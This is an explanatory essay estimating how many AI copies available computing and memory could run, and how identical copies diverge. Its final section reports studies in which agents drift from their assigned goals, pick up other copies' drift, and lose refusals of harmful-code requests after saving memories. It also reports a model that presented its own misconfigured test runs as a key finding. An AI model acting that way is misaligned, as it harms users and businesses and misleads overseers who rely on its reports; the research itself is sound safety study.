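The older method of dividing computing power by the needs of a human brain gives a much lower number. At 10¹⁵ FLOP/s, a brain needs 8.6 × 10¹⁹ FLOP per day, so OpenAI's 10²⁵ FLOP per day would support about 116,000 brains. Epoch AI rounds this to 100,000 and describes it as around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, but that estimate, 7 million, is only 70 times as large.

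Even a factor of 70 overstates the disagreement, because the simulated brains run 24 hours a day, while each digital worker in the token estimate does only eight hours of work. If the brain method also counts eight hours a day as one worker, it gives about 350,000 workers, a twentieth of the token estimate's 7 million.

Much of the remaining gap arises because the two figures cover different things. The brain figure is a guess at the computing needed for everything a person's mind does. The token figure covers only tasks that GPT-5 can already complete, and a specialised system can do some of those with less computation than a brain, as a pocket calculator does with long division. So 5 × 10¹³ FLOP/s is an estimate of the computing needed in 2025 to match a worker on part of a job. It may be too low for the whole job, because the remaining parts, such as work that runs for weeks or depends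 on scattered documents, are likely to need longer contexts and more attempts.

### Sessions by the hundred million

Epoch AI next estimated how many agents could run at once, counting each continuously running session as one agent. In *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, Li and Bye (2026) projected shipments of high-bandwidth memory from 2025 through 2027, because the supply of this memory limits AI chip production. They converted the total into a number of Nvidia GB300 chips and multiplied it by the number of agents each chip can run at once.

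The result is tens to hundreds of millions of agents if they use the most capable models of 2026. The central estimate is about 1.9 billion with DeepSeek V4 Pro, which needs less hardware to run.

Li and Bye convert agents to full-time employees by hours worked. An agent can run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, so they count each agent as 4.2 employees. By this rule, the agents on top models would supply the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees, which implies 33 to 167 million sessions. The DeepSeek agents would supply the hours of 8 billion employees. For comparison, the United States has an estimated 100 million knowledge workers.

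These figures cover three years of chip production for the whole world, whereas the previous year's estimate of 7 million covered the part of one company's chips that ran models, so the difference between them does not measure growth. The figures also don't account for how much work the tokens produce, so an agent that runs all night and achieves nothing still adds to the total. Li and Bye acknowledge that the comparison counts only hours, that agents can work much faster than people, and that the quality of their work varies.

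The earlier token rates give a rough check on the figure of 4.2. A session that writes 50 tokens per second without a break produces about 30 million tokens in a week. A person's five-day week of software work corresponds to between 4 million and 40 million GPT-5 tokens, so the session would match between 0.75 and 7.5 people. The 4.2 from the hours rule falls within that range, but the comparison holds only for work that the model can do.

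Estimates based on tokens can mislead as well, because most of the tokens agents use come from rereading text. According to Tom's Hardware's *AI agents use 5x more tokens than humans as cached prompts explode*, agents used 7.3 trillion tokens in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many different models, while people used 1.4 trillion. More than 85% of the agents' tokens came from cached prompts, which are text that the model has already processed and whose intermediate results the chips still hold. Rereading this text takes far less computing than processing it again. Counting every token as new work would overstate the agents' work almost sevenfold.

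### Whether the work is good enough

All these conversions assume that the model finishes the job. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) tested this in *We tried to automate Epoch* by giving six leading models tasks that Epoch AI's staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. They marked the results against the standards they would apply to an employee. A score of 100% would mean that Epoch AI could safely hand the task over to the model.

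The best models, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the requirements on average. If a person had submitted the work, Epoch AI would have rejected every piece or sent it back for revision. In one pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra set the token limit so low that 22% of its runs could not return an answer, then presented the failures as a key finding about the models it was testing. The models did better at coding and data analysis than at tasks that required judgment.

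Counting such a model as 0.65 of a worker would probably overstate its value. Hong and colleagues warn that the models may be meeting the easier requirements, and a person has to find the faulty third of the work before anyone can use the rest. Work of this quality may be of very little use to a developer who wants copies to do research that nobody has time to check.

Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable chart on the first attempt, and Epoch AI now partly automates that step. Automation seems likely to continue one task at a time, with the number of useful AI workers for each task jumping from almost none to very many as models become reliable at it.

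*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reported another round with newer models. None of the six met the employee standard, though two of them had the highest scores on Epoch AI's index of general capability.

Results from other kinds of work are lower still. In the Remote Labor Index, human evaluators compare an AI's work with a paid professional's on real freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis. According to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of projects when the benchmark came out. Claude Fable 5 later reached 15.8%.

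Extra copies help only with projects that the agent can sometimes complete, and someone still has to recognise the good attempts. If an agent with a success rate of 15.8% had that same chance on every attempt at any project, it would need about six attempts for each acceptable project, and its owner could divide the number of workers by six. But the agent will fail every time at a project it can't do at all.

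The Decoder's *New benchmark exposes how badly AI struggles with real knowledge work* describes a test in which models take on projects lasting several weeks, with thousands of emails, transcripts and data files to search. Claude Fable 5 did best, but it met every requirement on only 3% of tasks. It cost over $31 per task, compared with about four cents for DeepSeek V4 Flash, so the same budget would buy more than 800 times as many attempts by the cheaper model. The number of sessions a budget can buy is almost no guide to how much of this work would get done, because even the most expensive model rarely completes it.

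### Longer reasoning, fewer workers

If a model reasons for longer or makes many attempts at each problem, its answers improve, but the same chips complete fewer tasks. If each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the chips can run only a hundredth as many human-equivalent workers.

If each task takes a hundred times as much computation, the same chips can do the work of only a hundredth as many workers, though the number of running sessions may not fall. When the extra computation goes into one long chain of reasoning, the chips run about as many sessions as before, but each spends a hundred times as long on its task. If it goes into a hundred parallel attempts instead, every task finishes at the old speed but uses a hundred sessions. A hundredfold increase would cut Epoch AI's 7 million digital workers to 70,000, fewer than the brain method gives for the same hardware.

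*Inference compute scaling might imply we first get fewer, smarter AIs* bases its criticism of the older counts on this effect. Extra reasoning also lets a developer reach human level earlier, with a smaller training run and at a time when it has fewer chips.

The two effects multiply in the trade-off that Erdil and Besiroglu describe. Suppose a developer could train a human-level AI and run 450,000 human-equivalents on the training cluster, but instead stops at a hundredth of the training computation and makes up the difference with longer reasoning. If the trade-off's exponent c is 1, each unit of work then takes a hundred times as much computation. If training takes the same time, the cluster is also a hundred times smaller. The number of human-equivalents therefore falls by a factor of 10,000, to 45.

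This case is extreme and depends on an uncertain value of c. The developer can also reverse the trade-off later by training a larger model that needs less reasoning for the same task. But it shows how a company might announce a human-level AI with only enough chips to run a few dozen copies. Forecasters who assume that the first human-level AI will work at ten tokens per second would miss this possibility.

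### The falling price of a given ability

But the price of a given level of ability falls quickly once a model has reached it. In September 2026, Epoch AI estimated that AI prices were falling by a factor of 13 per year. If the computation needed for a task fell at the same rate, the decline would offset a hundredfold increase from longer reasoning in a little under two years. The chips that run 70,000 workers in the example above could run about 900,000 after one year and 12 million after two.

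Some of this comes from models that need fewer tokens. IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that the new Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra on a test of professional work, at less than a third of the cost. OpenAI had cut the price per token by only 20%, so if cost is simply tokens times price, the new model used well under half as many tokens. On another of OpenAI's tests, however, output tokens fell by just 22%. All of these results are OpenAI's own.

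Hardware has also become better suited to running agents. Li finds in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the capacity of AI chips to run agents grew much faster than their raw computing power, which rose 2.6-fold. A forecast based only on FLOP/s would have missed almost half of the growth in capacity.

Companies are also buying more hardware. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* estimates that Anthropic's spending on computing is growing fourfold per year. If the price of a given ability falls 13-fold in a year while spending rises fourfold, the company can run about 50 times as much of that ability as the year before. This is a rough guide, because market prices also reflect profit margins, and Anthropic's own costs may not fall as fast as the prices its customers pay.

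A 13-fold annual fall in cost would quickly outweigh most of the other uncertainties in these estimates, but it applies to abilities that models already have, so it can't be used to predict the cost of the first system to reach a new level. Developers often use cheaper computation to attempt harder work, so a task can still cost $31 even years after the price of simple answers has collapsed. The first human-level AI will by definition be at the frontier, and may be expensive to run even if a copy of it costs a tenth as much a year later.

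Customers may also want most of the extra capacity. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for tokens appeared to be growing much faster than supply. Li and Bye think there could instead be a glut. They calculate that using a fifth of the projected computing to serve paying users at 2026 prices would bring in $2.6 to $5.3 trillion per year, whereas the leading developers' revenue is on course for roughly $1 trillion by the end of 2027. In a shortage, a developer would have to turn away customers to put copies to work on alignment, while in a glut, a large safety workforce could run on chips that might otherwise stand idle.

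### When reaching human level already takes a collective

The calculations so far have treated a human-level worker as one model that may need a lot of reasoning. But the first human-level AI might be many sessions working together, none of which could do a professional's job alone. *How large of an army could you make* raises this possibility with its group of small models that delegate to one another. A commenter on *Counting AGIs* argued that this was the likely outcome.

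He argued that training a larger model eventually brings diminishing returns, and so does each way of using more computation at run time. Developers who want to reach transformative AI as early as possible will therefore push all of these methods to their limits, and one of the methods may be a swarm of millions of copies. He regarded such a swarm as another form of extra reasoning, and would not have expected any single member to be human-level. He also doubted that more computation at run time could substitute for more training the way estimates like those in *Counting AGIs* assume, because the system might need as much of both as possible.

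If he is right, developers would already be using amplification when AI reaches human level. They would reach that level by dividing work among many weaker copies, comparing their answers and combining the results. The number of human-level AIs would then be the total number of sessions divided by the number in each collective. The cluster with 450,000 sessions could run 450 collectives of a thousand sessions each, or just one if human-level work required all 450,000.

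*Counting AGIs* agrees that this could happen and says that its capabilities-per-token factor is meant to cover it. Multiplying by the factor does account for the extra computing, since if a thousand sessions do the work of one person, each counts as a thousandth of a person. But this calculation assumes that each session adds an equal share of human-level ability. Half of the sessions might do half the work, or they might be unable to do the hardest parts at all.

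A serious objection to building a forecast on this scenario is that it might not last long. Another commenter accepted that the very first human-level AI might use absurd amounts of computation. But he argued that a system using many orders of magnitude more computation than a brain must waste a lot of it, and that a human-level AI could look for that waste itself. He expected the computation it needed to drop sharply within hours or days, after which the ordinary estimates would apply.

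A third participant doubted this. He thought such a system would amount to about one more Einstein, which might speed up existing AI companies by a factor of 1.2. He argued that these companies already employ outstanding researchers, who don't produce sudden leaps every few days. The reply was that some kinds of improvement have very short feedback cycles, so an AI working on them could make substantial progress in days.

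Past price declines are more consistent with the slower view. At a 13-fold decline per year, a thousandfold reduction takes about two years and eight months. If one additional brilliant researcher makes progress 1.2 times as fast, the reduction still takes more than two years. Progress would start slowly and speed up as efficiency gains made room for more collectives. A developer that began with one human-equivalent would have 13 after a year and 169 after two, far fewer than the thousands of people who already work on AI. The AI's own contribution would be small for most of that time, and experiments would take chips away from running it.

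The computing needed could fall faster than past declines suggest, though, because a hastily assembled collective could be unusually wasteful. If most of its sessions go on failed attempts, its developers could train a single model to imitate only the successful ones. This technique, called distillation, might eliminate much of the computing at once. Preparing the examples and training the new model would still take time, probably weeks or months if it needed a large training run. A reduction of a thousandfold or more therefore seems unlikely within hours or days, but the collective could plausibly need much less computing within the first year.

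During that period, the three-step strategy would lack the large number of AI copies it relies on. Developers would have a human-level AI to study, but each trial would take up many sessions, or in the worst case the whole cluster, so they could not run ten thousand tests as they could with a single model. They would also need to trust both the model and the arrangement that divides the work and combines the answers.

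The tree of assistants would also need more computation. If each of the 15,625 copies at the bottom of the earlier six-level tree has to be a human-level collective of a thousand sessions, that level alone needs 15.6 million sessions. Developers could use the weaker copies as the assistants instead, but then the computation would go toward reaching human level, which is the starting point in the proposals for amplification.

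## How memory and speed limit the number of copies

The estimates so far count only the arithmetic that copies need. A chip also has to store the model's weights and each copy's context, and read them from memory for every token it produces. With long contexts, a chip can run out of memory while most of its arithmetic capacity is unused. Memory and network delays also limit how fast a single copy can think.

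### Why copies are cheap in bulk

A chip takes much longer to read a weight from memory than to do the arithmetic with it. Each second, an Nvidia H100 can read about 3.6 terabytes and do about 10¹⁵ FLOP. If it runs a model with 8 billion weights of two bytes each, reading them all takes 4.4 milliseconds, while the arithmetic for one token takes 0.016 milliseconds. A chip that served only one session would spend more than 99% of its time waiting for memory.

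Developers avoid this waste by batching, which means using each reading of the weights to produce the next token for many sessions at once. Erdil (2025), in *Inference economics of language models*, works out how large a batch should be. For a model with N weights of p bytes each, on a chip that reads B bytes and does C FLOP per second, a batch of b sessions gets its next tokens after

max(pN/B, 2Nb/C) seconds.

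The first term is the time for reading the weights and the second is the time for the arithmetic. They are equal when b = pC/2B, which is about 280 sessions on an H100 for a model of any size. Adding sessions takes no extra time until that number is reached, after which the sessions slow one another down and the cost per token stops falling. A developer who can run one copy can therefore run a few hundred on the same hardware at little extra cost, as long as the copies share weights and have short contexts.

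Many recent models need even larger batches because they are mixtures of experts, in which each token uses only a few of the model's many blocks of weights, called experts. *Insights into DeepSeek-V3* (Zhao, Deng and colleagues, 2025) reports that DeepSeek-V3, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion for each token. The paper's calculations assume that each expert handles about 32 tokens at a time. DeepSeek's newer V4.1-Flash picks 6 of 384 experts for each token, so a batch would need about 2,000 sessions to give each expert that many tokens. A developer who ran only a few dozen copies of such a model would waste most of the hardware's capacity.

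### The memory each copy needs for itself

A language model calculates lists of numbers, called keys and values, for every token in its context. When it produces a new token, it uses the keys to find which earlier tokens matter and takes information from their values, a process called attention. Recalculating all the keys and values for each new token would be very slow, so the chip stores them in a key-value cache. The cache grows with the context, and copies with different contexts need separate caches.

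Suppose a model with 37 billion active weights runs on a chip that does 3 × 10¹⁴ useful FLOP per second, about 30% of an H100's peak. Each token takes 7.4 × 10¹⁰ FLOP, so the chip can produce about 4,000 tokens per second, enough for 400 copies at ten tokens per second. If each copy has a context of 100,000 tokens and needs 70 KB of cache per token, its cache takes up 7 GB. A chip with 80 GB of memory can then hold only 11 copies, even if the weights are stored elsewhere.

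The figures in the example are DeepSeek-V3's. Zhao and colleagues report that the model needs 70.272 KB of cache per token, compared with 516 KB for Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They also estimate that training takes about 250 billion FLOP per token. Producing a token should take a third of that, about 83 billion, which is close to the 74 billion in the example.

V3's weights also take up memory, and at one byte each they fill more than eight of these chips. A group of 16 chips would have room left for 86 copies, or about five per chip, and a group of 64 would have room for 633, or almost ten per chip.

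The figure of 400 copies is also too high for contexts this long, because the usual rule of two FLOP per weight leaves out attention. Zhao and colleagues note that attention usually takes most of the running time when contexts are long. Just reading 11 full caches takes about 21 milliseconds, which limits each copy to 47 tokens per second and the whole chip to about 500. Long contexts therefore reduce the number of copies by a factor of about 36 and the chip's tokens per second by a factor of at least eight.

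Limited memory affects a tree of assistants much less than a workforce. Four hundred copies would fit on the chip if each had a context of about 2,800 tokens, which may be enough to answer one narrow question. A worker needs far more, since a five-day week of human thought comes to 1.2 million tokens at Epoch AI's rate of 240,000 per working day. The cache for that would take 84 GB, which is more memory than the chip has. A worker could save notes and clear its context, but it would lose whatever it left out of the notes.

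### Smaller caches in 2026

Newer models need much less cache. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes two ways of merging the cache entries for neighbouring tokens, which reduce the number of entries to about a quarter and about 1/128. vLLM is open-source software for running language models, and its developers calculate that the cache for a context of about a million tokens takes 9.62 GiB with V4, compared with 83.9 GiB for a model built like its predecessor, V3.2. Storing the cached numbers less precisely roughly halves V4's figure.

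V4.1-Flash shrinks the cache further by having several layers share one set of entries and storing each number in about four bits. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports a cache of 890 bytes per token, about a quarter the size of V4-Flash's and 1/437 the size of the cache in DeepSeek's first model. The table applies the example to four models, again with 100,000 tokens of context per copy and the weights stored elsewhere.

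| Model | Active weights | Cache per token | Copies by arithmetic | Copies by memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 516 KB | 37 | 1 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 37 billion | 70 KB | 405 | 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 49 billion | about 4.9 KB | 306 | 162 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 16 billion | 0.89 KB | 938 | 899 |

With V4.1-Flash, memory and computing power allow almost the same number of copies. A cluster with enough computing power for 450,000 copies would have memory for about 12,000 with V3's cache, but 430,000 with V4.1-Flash's. Attention also takes much less computation in the newer model, where lengthening the context from 4,000 tokens to a million increases the arithmetic per token by only a quarter.

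It is less clear whether a human-level AI could work with so small a cache. In DeepSeek's tests, V4.1-Flash performs better overall than V4-Flash, which has a larger cache. But it still does worse than much larger models on scientific tasks that need expert knowledge, which a workforce doing research would often face. Longer contexts would also take up some of the memory saved. With a million tokens each, only about 90 copies of V4.1-Flash would fit in 80 GB.

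These limits apply only to running copies, so a developer could keep far more copies than it could run at once. DeepSeek moves the caches of inactive sessions to solid-state drives and keeps them for at least 72 hours. A paused copy of V4.1-Flash with a million tokens of context takes up 890 MB, so a one-terabyte drive could hold about 1,100 of them. If the cache has been deleted, the chip can rebuild it from the text. V4.1-Flash uses only 8 billion weights per token when reading, so rebuilding a million tokens takes about a minute on the chip in the example, not counting the computation for attention.

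### Copies with a shared history

Copies whose contexts begin with the same text can share the cache for that text. Suppose a developer starts many copies of DeepSeek-V3 from the same 90,000 tokens of instructions and documents. The shared cache takes 6.3 GB, however many copies use it. If each copy adds 10,000 tokens of its own, it needs another 0.7 GB, and 104 copies fit in 80 GB. Once each has added 100,000 tokens, only 10 fit.

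Copies use more memory as they diverge, even when they all keep the same weights. The developer can start with a hundred copies of one well-informed worker, but as the copies build up separate experience, the developer has to add chips, pause some copies or shorten their contexts.

The shared text must also be identical from the first token, because a token's keys and values depend on everything before it. Two copies that read the same ten reports in different orders can share the cache only up to the first difference. Starting a hundred sessions from one copy that has read the reports therefore takes much less memory and computation than having a hundred copies read them separately in different orders.

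### Copies that change their own weights

A copy could also learn by changing its weights. If each copy of DeepSeek-V3 had its own full set of weights, storing them would take nine 80 GB chips per copy. One chip can hold the caches of 11 copies that share weights, so the number of copies would fall by a factor of about a hundred. The developer would also lose the benefit of batching, because each reading of the weights would serve only one copy.

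Small add-on weights avoid most of this cost. In low-rank adaptation (LoRA), the original weights W stay fixed and training produces two thin matrices, A and B, whose product is added to them. The chip calculates

x(W + AB) = xW + xAB,

where x is the input. The large calculation, xW, is the same for every copy, so the chip can do it for the whole batch at once. Only xAB is private. For a 4,096 × 4,096 block of weights, an adapter of rank 8 (the width of the thin matrices) has 65,536 numbers, 0.4% as many as the block itself.

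In *S-LoRA*, Sheng, Cao and colleagues (2023) measured how many requests a single 80 GB chip could handle when running a language model with 7 billion weights and different numbers of adapters. Their system handled 8.05 requests per second with 5 adapters and 7.61 with 2,000, or 5% fewer. When they merged each adapter into its own full copy of the weights, the chip handled 2.04 requests per second with 5 copies and ran out of memory at 100. With a mix of larger adapters, going from 5 to 2,000 reduced their system's rate by about 10%.

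Sheng and colleagues kept the 2,000 adapters in the computer's ordinary memory and loaded onto the chip only those that the current batch needed, so the adapters did not all run at once. A developer could offer thousands of specialised versions of an AI this way, but the number running at any moment would still depend on the chip's memory.

Whatever a copy can learn in a small adapter takes very little of that memory to store. In the 7-billion-weight model, a rank-8 adapter takes about 17 MB, as much as the cache for 32 tokens of text. With a compressed cache like V4.1-Flash's, though, the same 17 MB would hold about 19,000 tokens, so keeping notes in the copy's context might work just as well.

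*S-LoRA* measures only the resources needed to run finished adapters. A copy that kept learning as it worked would also need computation for training. Training on a token takes about three times as much computation as producing one, so a copy that trained on everything it wrote would need about four times as much as one that didn't train, or somewhat less if it trained only an adapter. *DeepSeek-V4* mentions this kind of online learning only as something that more efficient processing of long contexts might make possible. For now, developers can more easily let copies diverge through their contexts and small adapters than by giving each copy its own full set of weights.

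### Many slow copies or fewer fast ones

A developer can make each copy faster by spreading the model over more chips, so that each chip reads only a small share of the weights. But the chips then have to exchange results several times in every layer of the network, and these exchanges take longer as the group grows. For a group of G chips with the best batch size, Erdil approximates the time per token as

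2Lkt(√G − 1) + pN/(GB),

where L is the number of layers, k is the number of exchanges in each layer and t is the delay between neighbouring chips, about a microsecond. Adding chips reduces the second term but increases the first.

Meta's Llama 3 70B has 80 layers and needs four exchanges in each. With H100s, the formula gives a minimum of about 4.1 milliseconds per token, or 240 tokens per second, using roughly 25 chips. Adding more chips makes each copy slower. At the fastest setting, a token takes up to three times as much chip time as the arithmetic requires, so the same hardware produces about a third as many tokens in total. In Erdil's 2024 data, the fastest commercial service using Nvidia chips ran this model at about 150 tokens per second.

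Better networks raise the limit on speed. Zhao and colleagues calculate a theoretical maximum of 67 tokens per second for DeepSeek-V3 on an ordinary data-centre network, and about 1,200 on an Nvidia system that connects 72 chips much more closely. They have not tested the higher figure, and both figures assume that attention takes little time. A small extra module can also increase speed by predicting the next few tokens, which the full model then checks all at once. V4.1-Flash predicts up to five tokens at a time this way.

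Fast copies also need less memory for the same output. A million tokens per second could come from 100,000 copies at ten tokens per second or from 1,000 copies at a thousand. If every copy has the same length of context, the faster group needs a hundredth as much cache. Limited memory is therefore a reason to run fewer, faster copies, up to the speed that network delays allow.

### A hundred times human speed

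The forum post *How large of an army could you make* estimates that the first human-level AI will be at least 100 times as fast as a person. For one of its two arguments, the post cites an estimate that Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion weights, could produce a token in 0.7 milliseconds. It concludes that Chinchilla writes about 1,050 times as fast as a person typing 40 words a minute.

Llama 3 70B is the same size, and the fastest service running it in Erdil's data took almost ten times as long per token. At 150 tokens per second, the model writes about 170 times as fast as a person types, but only about 18 times as fast as a person thinks, using Epoch AI's rate of 8.4 tokens per second for human thought. Running 100 times as fast as human thought would take 840 tokens per second, which is within the theoretical limit for DeepSeek-V3 on the faster network.

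The post's other argument starts from the brain. A signal takes at least half a millisecond to cross a synapse, so a brain can carry out at most 2,000 such steps in sequence each second. Assuming 1 to 100 operations per step, the post calculates that a chip could run a simulated brain 60,000 to 6 million times as fast as the real one. The post notes that network and memory delays would reduce this speedup. Its figures for Chinchilla suggest that delays and other practical limits make a token take about 350 times as long as the roughly 0.002 milliseconds needed for sequential arithmetic alone.

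Erdil's formula suggests that much larger models would be slower. The post's argument for almost equal speed is that they need few extra steps in sequence, but they also have more weights to read. With the number of layers fixed, the shortest possible time per token grows with the cube root of the number of weights. A model with 3 × 10¹⁴ weights, the post's assumption for human-level AI, would take about 16 times as long per token as Chinchilla on the same chips. A mixture of experts would lose less speed, because it uses only some of its weights for each token. Chips will also probably improve.

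The number of tokens a task takes matters even more. GPT-5 uses 100,000 to a million tokens for an hour of human software work. A model that wrote that many one after another at 150 tokens per second would take between 11 minutes and almost two hours, making it between half as fast and five times as fast as the person. At 1,200 tokens per second, it would be about 4 to 43 times as fast. To be a hundred times as fast, it would have to write 2,800 to 28,000 tokens per second, unless it needed fewer tokens or could split the task between copies. A hundredfold speed-up is therefore plausible for tasks that need few tokens, but it is too high as a minimum for professional work in general.

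### Copies and speeds in AI 2027

In AI 2027, a detailed scenario from April 2025, AI systems far surpass people by the end of 2027. In *Compute Forecast*, a supplement to AI 2027, Dean (2025) estimates how many copies the scenario's leading AI company could use for research. He starts from memory bandwidth, because the chips have to read the weights and the caches for every token.

Dean's calculation uses a hypothetical chip for 2027 with 17.8 terabytes of memory that can read 720 terabytes per second. A model with 10 trillion weights takes up 5 terabytes, and another 11 are available for caches. With contexts of 20,000 tokens, he calculates that each chip could serve 440 copies. Producing one token for every copy means reading all 16 terabytes of weights and caches, so each copy runs at 45 tokens per second. A thousand chips could run 440,000 copies.

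At the other extreme, he spreads each set of weights over ten chips and uses it to run only ten copies. The same thousand chips then run 1,000 copies, each at 1,350 tokens per second. Each copy is 30 times as fast, but there are only 1/440 as many, so total output falls by a factor of 15.

His forecast for 2027 lies between these extremes. It assumes that 6% of the company's computing goes to running AI researchers. The last column of the table converts the output into a number of people, counting each person as ten tokens per second.

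| Quarter of 2027 | Weights in model | Copies | Tokens per second each | Equivalent in people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 10 trillion | 300,000 | 230 | 6.9 million |
| Second | 10 trillion | 400,000 | 290 | 11.6 million |
| Third | 5 trillion | 500,000 | 360 | 18 million |
| Fourth | 2 trillion | 600,000 | 430 | 26 million |

The first row follows from his assumptions if each set of weights is spread over four chips and serves 300 copies. For the end of the year, the forecast's summary gives about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed, or 500 words per second. That is about two and a half times the output in the last row.

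Dean's speeds depend on chips exchanging data very quickly. He assumes a model with 250 layers, and with four exchanges in each layer, Erdil's formula gives about 4.3 milliseconds per token for exchanges between ten chips. That would limit the fastest copies to about 230 tokens per second instead of 1,350. The copies in the first row of the table would run at about 160 tokens per second instead of 230.

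The number of copies depends on the size of each copy's cache. Dean's figures imply 1.25 MB per token, which is about a tenth of what his model's stated dimensions would need without compression, but about 1,400 times what V4.1-Flash uses. He also assumes short contexts of 20,000 tokens, or about 40 minutes of human thought. If each copy had 100,000 tokens, a chip would hold 88 copies instead of 440. If a human-level AI could use a cache nearly as small as V4.1-Flash's, it would save far more memory than the longer contexts would add. The same hardware might then run more copies than Dean expected, but each would probably be slower.

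## How identical copies come to differ

Copies that start with the same instructions need more memory and become harder to predict as they accumulate experience. A copy's behavior depends on its weights and its state. The state is everything the copy carries from one step to the next, including its context, saved notes and any changes to its weights.

Copies can come to differ in what they know, how they behave and what they are trying to achieve. Suppose a shop runs two copies as customer-service agents. If one learns that a supplier has gone bankrupt, the two know different things. If it also starts giving refunds more readily, they behave differently. If it goes on to pursue high customer ratings in whatever job it gets, even when this harms its employer, their goals differ too. Differences in knowledge make a workforce more useful, but differences in goals could make it dangerous and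 are the hardest to check, because people can usually observe only what a copy writes and does.

A change in knowledge can act like a change in goals. Herd (2025), in *LLM AGI will have memory, and memory changes alignment*, gives the example of an AI whose core values are to be helpful, harmless and honest to people. If it concludes that some animals or AI systems count as people, and saves that belief, it will apply the same values very differently. Most of what an AI learns at work, such as which folder a report belongs in, makes it better at its job without altering its aims. Herd would like developers to block the beliefs that shift an AI's aims, but doubts they can separate these neatly from useful learning.

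Herd describes three kinds of memory that AI agents could use, and each could make copies diverge. The table lists them from least to most persistent.

| Route | What the copy stores | How it affects later behaviour | What removes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context | The text of the current session | The copy uses it to produce every new token | Starting a new session |
| Saved notes | Text, past cases or small programs, kept outside the session | The copy reads them into a later context | Deleting the notes or restoring an earlier version |
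| Changed weights | New values for the weights or for a small adapter | They affect every token, whatever the context | Reloading the original weights |

Restarting a session clears only the context. A copy that keeps notes will read them again in the next session, and any changes to a copy's weights will remain.

### Drift within a session

Over a long session, a copy may gradually stop doing the job its developer gave it. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report: Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, measured this in a simulated investment firm where a language model managed the portfolio. Its system prompt (the developer's instructions at the start of the context) gave it the goal of either maximising profits or minimising the carbon emissions of the companies in the portfolio. In each simulated quarter, the model received news and emails, then bought or sold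 shares. Some messages pushed it towards the opposite goal without ordering it to switch. For example, an email might argue that putting profits first would help pension funds.

The researchers calculated drift as

φ_b − φ_e,

where φ_b is the share of the available money that the model invested in line with its goal when nobody put pressure on it, and φ_e is the share when they did. If a model invested 80% correctly without pressure and 60% with it, it scored 0.2. They tested four models with 20 random seeds each. When the prompt simply stated that the goal was profit, the models' scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93. With emissions as the goal, they ranged from 0.25 to 0.37. A stronger prompt, which told the model to pursue its one goal and ignore the other, removed most of the drift.

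In a harder version, the model had to pursue profits until the fund reached a certain size and then return to reducing emissions. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's drift score for new investments never rose above zero in 240 runs, even after 64 steps and more than 90,000 tokens of pursuing profits. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after 16 steps. When the researchers added pressure and asked each model at the end to state its goal, GPT-4o mini gave one close to the competing goal in a large majority of runs.

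Arike and colleagues then looked for the cause. When they replaced the profit-seeking phase with a single message of the same length that repeated one token, most of the drift disappeared. When they replaced the model's own past replies with a nonsense sentence, drift increased with the number of replies, as though the model were continuing a pattern. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant. If they are right, a copy's past actions influence it more than the length of its session does. In that case, a copy that has spent weeks on one kind of work may keep doing it after its instructions call for something else.

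Newer models resist pressure much better. *Inherited Goal Drift* (Menon, Saebo and colleagues, 2026) tested five of them in a similar simulation, including two both with and without extended reasoning. All stayed at or near zero drift for 30 steps, unlike GPT-4o mini. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the original goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Gemini 2.5 Flash continued the drift and generally made it worse.

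In a longer test in which the goal changed, GPT-5.1 was the only model that consistently recovered within ten steps of taking over from GPT-4o mini. Most of the others recognised the right goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the shares GPT-4o mini had bought for the old goal.

These handovers resemble a workforce more closely than a single long session does, because copies would often continue one another's projects. A copy could pick up a mistake from another copy's history that it would not have made itself. Its own history may also keep it pursuing an old goal after its instructions change. Menon and colleagues had models pursue profits for 15 steps, then rewrote the system prompt to make low emissions the goal. Qwen3-235B and the standard Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently failed to switch. Claude with extended reasoning usually switched, and the GPT and Gemini models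 did so reliably.

In both studies the goals came from a prompt and were direct opposites, so the results may not apply to goals that training has built into the weights. Menon and colleagues also got different results in a simulated emergency room, where the model had to decide which patients to treat first. Starting a new session with the original instructions removes this kind of drift, unless the developer copies the old history across.

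### Notes that outlast the session

Saved notes can change a copy's behaviour in ways that have little to do with the notes' subject. Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *Your Agent May Misevolve*, had a coding agent based on Qwen3-Coder-480B work through three rounds of real software problems and summarise the strategies that had helped. They then asked the agent for harmful code, with and without those strategies in its context. The model's weights were unchanged, but the agent refused 99.4% of the requests without the strategies and 54.4% with them. The share of requests that produced working harmful results rose from 0.6% to 20.6%.

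Shao and colleagues suspect that the agent relied on its past experience without reflecting on it. Telling it to treat the memories as references rather than rules raised its refusal rate to 66.9% of the requests, which recovered only about a quarter of the loss.

The researchers also tested seven leading models on 40 cases in sales, customer service, medicine and finance. Each model received records of past actions and the feedback on them, followed by a new request. In one medical case, a user had been shot, and Gemini 2.5 Pro only offered reassurance and suggested deep breathing. On average, the models acted against the interests of the user or the business in 71.8% of cases with the records and in none without them. The researchers wrote the records by hand, so the experiment shows how strongly a misleading record can affect a model, but not how often an agent would build up such a record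 at work.

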